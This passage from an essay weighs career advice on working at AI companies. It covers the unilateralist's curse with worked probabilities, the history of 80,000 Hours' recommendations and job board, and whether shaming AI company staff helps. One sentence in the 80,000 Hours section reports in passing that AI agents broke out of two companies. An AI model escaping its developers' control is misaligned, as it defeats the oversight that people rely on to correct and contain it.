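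Conditions work best when listeners can check whether they meet them. People can count their savings, but they can't easily tell whether they are "less sensitive than average to incentives and social pressure", a quality 80,000 Hours now looks for. Anxiety or overconfidence may lead them to misjudge whether they have it. A private conversation with someone who knows them is a better way to find out than a lecture or an open letter.

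### The unilateralist's curse

Advice can also go wrong because so many people are in a position to give it. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, considered groups in which any member can bring about a result alone. Everyone wants what is best for all, but each has to estimate whether the result would be good. If it would be bad, most will see this and hold back, but whoever most overestimates its value may go ahead. They called this the unilateralist's curse. One of their examples is the release of rabbits in Australia. Many people could have done it, and in 1859 Thomas Austin released a dozen or two, expecting little harm.

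The idea comes from auctions. Armstrong (2016) explains in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* that the winner of an auction may have paid too much, because every other bidder thought the item was worth less.

If p is the chance that one person mistakes a harmful act for a good one, and N people judge independently, the chance that at least one of them makes the mistake is:

1 − (1 − p)^N

Suppose several advisers are each deciding whether to publish an appeal for safety researchers to quit. The appeal would in fact reduce the world's safety research by one year's worth. The advisers' estimates of this effect are normally distributed around the truth with a standard deviation of one year, so each adviser has a 16 per cent chance of thinking the appeal would do good.

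| Advisers | Chance that at least one publishes |
|---|---|
| 1 | 16% |
| 2 | 29% |
| 5 | 58% |
| 10 | 82% |

Suppose four of five advisers expect the appeal to lose 2.1, 1.4, 0.9 and 0.8 years of research, and the fifth expects it to gain 0.3. Their average estimate is a loss of 0.98 years, which is almost exactly right, but the fifth adviser publishes the appeal. None of the advisers is selfish or biased, and the appeal is published only because each acts on their own estimate.

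Career advice differs from releasing rabbits because the other four advisers can respond. If researchers heard all five and gave them equal weight, they would get the average view and stay in their jobs. Something like this happened in October 2026, when Bengio's letter and Alexander's objections to unilateral stopping both appeared. The curse is strongest when people who think an appeal is harmful decline to make it but don't argue against it.

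Contradictory advice doesn't always cancel out, because different people listen to different advisers. Suppose a field has 100 careful researchers and 100 unconcerned ones. An appeal to quit persuades 20 of the careful ones to leave, while a recruitment campaign brings in 20 more unconcerned ones. The field still has 200 researchers, but the careful share has fallen from 50 to 40 per cent.

The curse applies in full to a listener who hopes for a particular answer. Suppose a student wants to join a company where they would do harm, and each mentor has a 16 per cent chance of wrongly approving. A student who asks only one mentor will probably hear no, but one who keeps asking until somebody says yes has a 58 per cent chance of getting approval from one of the first five. The remedy is to decide beforehand whom to ask and then count all the answers.

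Bostrom and colleagues suggest that people who might act share their evidence, hold a vote and accept the result, or raise their own standards in case they are the most optimistic member of the group. In one version of their model, where good and bad initiatives start out equally likely, someone in a group of four should act only if their estimate exceeds the break-even point by at least one standard deviation. Under that rule, an adviser who expected a gain of 0.3 years would stay silent.

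The main objection is that some of the most valuable acts in history were unilateral. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going, though most colleagues with the same access would presumably have voted against leaking them. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* emphasises that Bostrom and colleagues concede the historical record doesn't clearly favour conformity. They reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that a fair vote on Ellsberg's leak might have included outsiders.

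They point out that people who judge an activity harmful often never acquire the ability to take part in it, so a vote among those who can will be skewed in its favour. A poll of AI company staff on whether it is right to work there, for example, would leave out everyone who had refused to. Jacob Coxon's colleagues might well have voted against his public resignation, but the people whose lives he thought were in danger had at least as good a claim to a vote.

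### How 80,000 Hours has advised people

80,000 Hours has published its advice on AI companies since 2023, so outsiders can see how the advice has changed. At first, 80,000 Hours thought OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all seemed "reasonably inclined towards safety", and it was not confident enough to recommend one over another. It thought many capabilities jobs, especially junior ones, would do no harm. For people early in their careers, it expected the skills and contacts to matter more than the work itself. It also told readers "Don't be a unilateralist", meaning that they should consult others.

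The current version, which dates mainly from August 2024, is more wary, though its overall verdict has not changed. 80,000 Hours now recommends that people avoid most jobs at these companies unless they trust the leadership enough to "feel awesome" about helping it succeed. It describes the attempt to dismiss Sam Altman and the departures from OpenAI's Superalignment team. It also warns that high pay can make it hard to leave, and that governments and independent evaluators may hesitate to hire someone who still owns shares in an AI company.

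80,000 Hours deserves credit for revising the page in response to evidence and dating the revision. But the page still ranks the companies by how they behaved in the summer of 2024, before AI agents broke out of two of them and before Anthropic withdrew its pledge to halt development. The page is now outdated, as 80,000 Hours warns readers it might soon be.

80,000 Hours based its advice on three surveys of experts and has published the answers to the first. The experts disagreed about much more than whether capabilities work is harmful. One told students not to worry, because the vast majority of student projects don't end up mattering very much. Another told people to find an employer that neither advances the frontier nor publishes its research or, failing that, not to work at all. A third recommended spending some time at an AI company and some outside, because people who stay inside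 tend to come to think that alignment will be fairly easy. Given this disagreement, an adviser can't honestly present any one recommendation to a student as the experts' consensus.

80,000 Hours' job board has attracted more criticism than its written advice. Raemon (2024), in *80,000 hours should remove OpenAI from the Job Board*, accused OpenAI of being manipulative and reckless and of failing to prioritise safety. Raemon accepted that some people might do good there, but thought they would need unusual skill and a clear plan, which a job board can't select for. 80,000 Hours replied that a listing is not an endorsement of the employer. It had already limited its OpenAI listings to security and direct safety work, and argued that even a reckless company should have people who stop others from stealing its models. It later rewrote the notes on the listings.

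The argument about security is a good one, but another critic argued that anybody qualified for a safety job at OpenAI has already heard of the company, so the listings will mostly change the plans of people who were undecided and took them as a sign of approval. That seems right for prominent research jobs, but it is less convincing for security specialists, who might never have thought of applying to an AI company.

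80,000 Hours has interests of its own. It runs searches for employers, and about half of the people hired in those searches were never in its database, according to one of its job advertisements. This gives it a reason to attract more candidates. Its largest funder is Karnofsky's Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. A footnote to the 2023 advice mentioned this connection, but only the current version also discloses his marriage to Anthropic's president and her shares in both Anthropic and OpenAI. Readers considering Anthropic in 2023 could have used that information. 80,000 Hours now offers a free AI career adviser that runs on Anthropic's model Claude Fable. There is no evidence that it favours Anthropic, but someone who asks it whether to work there should know that Anthropic made the model.

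80,000 Hours also influences people through the jobs it leaves off its job board. *Why we're increasing the AI focus of our job board* (2026) announced in July that the board would no longer carry mid-career and senior jobs in global health, animal welfare and climate change, because rapid AI progress had made work on AI look much more valuable by comparison. The board still posts junior jobs in those areas and links to other boards. The reasoning may be correct on average, but an experienced malaria researcher could be an exception, and will now have to look elsewhere to find out whether they are.

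### Shame and hostility

Some people would like to make work at AI companies disreputable. One reader thought the 2023 advice from 80,000 Hours was close to an article on whether to work for a leading oil company, and also compared it to advice on joining the Manhattan Project just after a physicist had calculated a 10 per cent chance that the first bomb would ignite the atmosphere. 80,000 Hours replied that a careful AI project could greatly reduce the danger, which was not true of an oil company or the bomb. The distinction is fair if such a project exists, and most of the disagreement about Plan C is over whether one does.

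Scott Alexander's 2022 comparison with the fossil fuel industry remains the best-known discussion of the question. He acknowledged that hostility can work, citing European rules on genetically modified crops and American restrictions on nuclear power, which had effectively stopped those industries. In both cases, though, the hostility worked through government rules, which apply even to people who feel no shame.

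If a campaign relied on shame alone, he wrote, the choice would be between OpenAI building superintelligence in 2040 and Facebook building it in 2044. He expected OpenAI to try whatever alignment methods existed by then, even at some expense, and was less hopeful that Facebook would. He made up the dates, and admitted that if the real ones were 2030 and 2060, thirty more years of research might be worth having a worse company in front. The leading American companies are now only a few months apart, so shaming the most careful one out of the race would gain far less than the four years in his example.

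Alexander also worried about losing the companies' cooperation. In 2022 one group was trying to get them to agree on a common policy for publishing dangerous results, and the companies were at least listening. Outsiders have more cooperation to lose now, since evaluators such as METR work with the companies' unreleased models. But companies that want the public to trust them can't easily cut off everyone who criticises them, and harsh criticism has harmed cooperation less than he feared. Dario Amodei answered Coxon's accusations within a week by saying that he mostly agreed.

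Criticism of a company's conduct is different from contempt for the people who work there. The outcry over OpenAI's non-disparagement agreements was about something executives had done and could reverse, and they reversed it. Raemon wanted OpenAI to be able to regain good standing, though only through actions that required sacrifice, because a company that can never regain respect has no reason to try. A junior engineer whose friends are ashamed of them can regain those friends' respect only by quitting, and the engineers who feel the shame most are likely to be the careful ones.

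Maria can tell Tom plainly that she thinks his work is dangerous and still invite him to dinner. If he sees managers ignore an alarming test result, he will need to talk to somebody outside the company, and he is unlikely to turn to Maria if she has stopped speaking to him.
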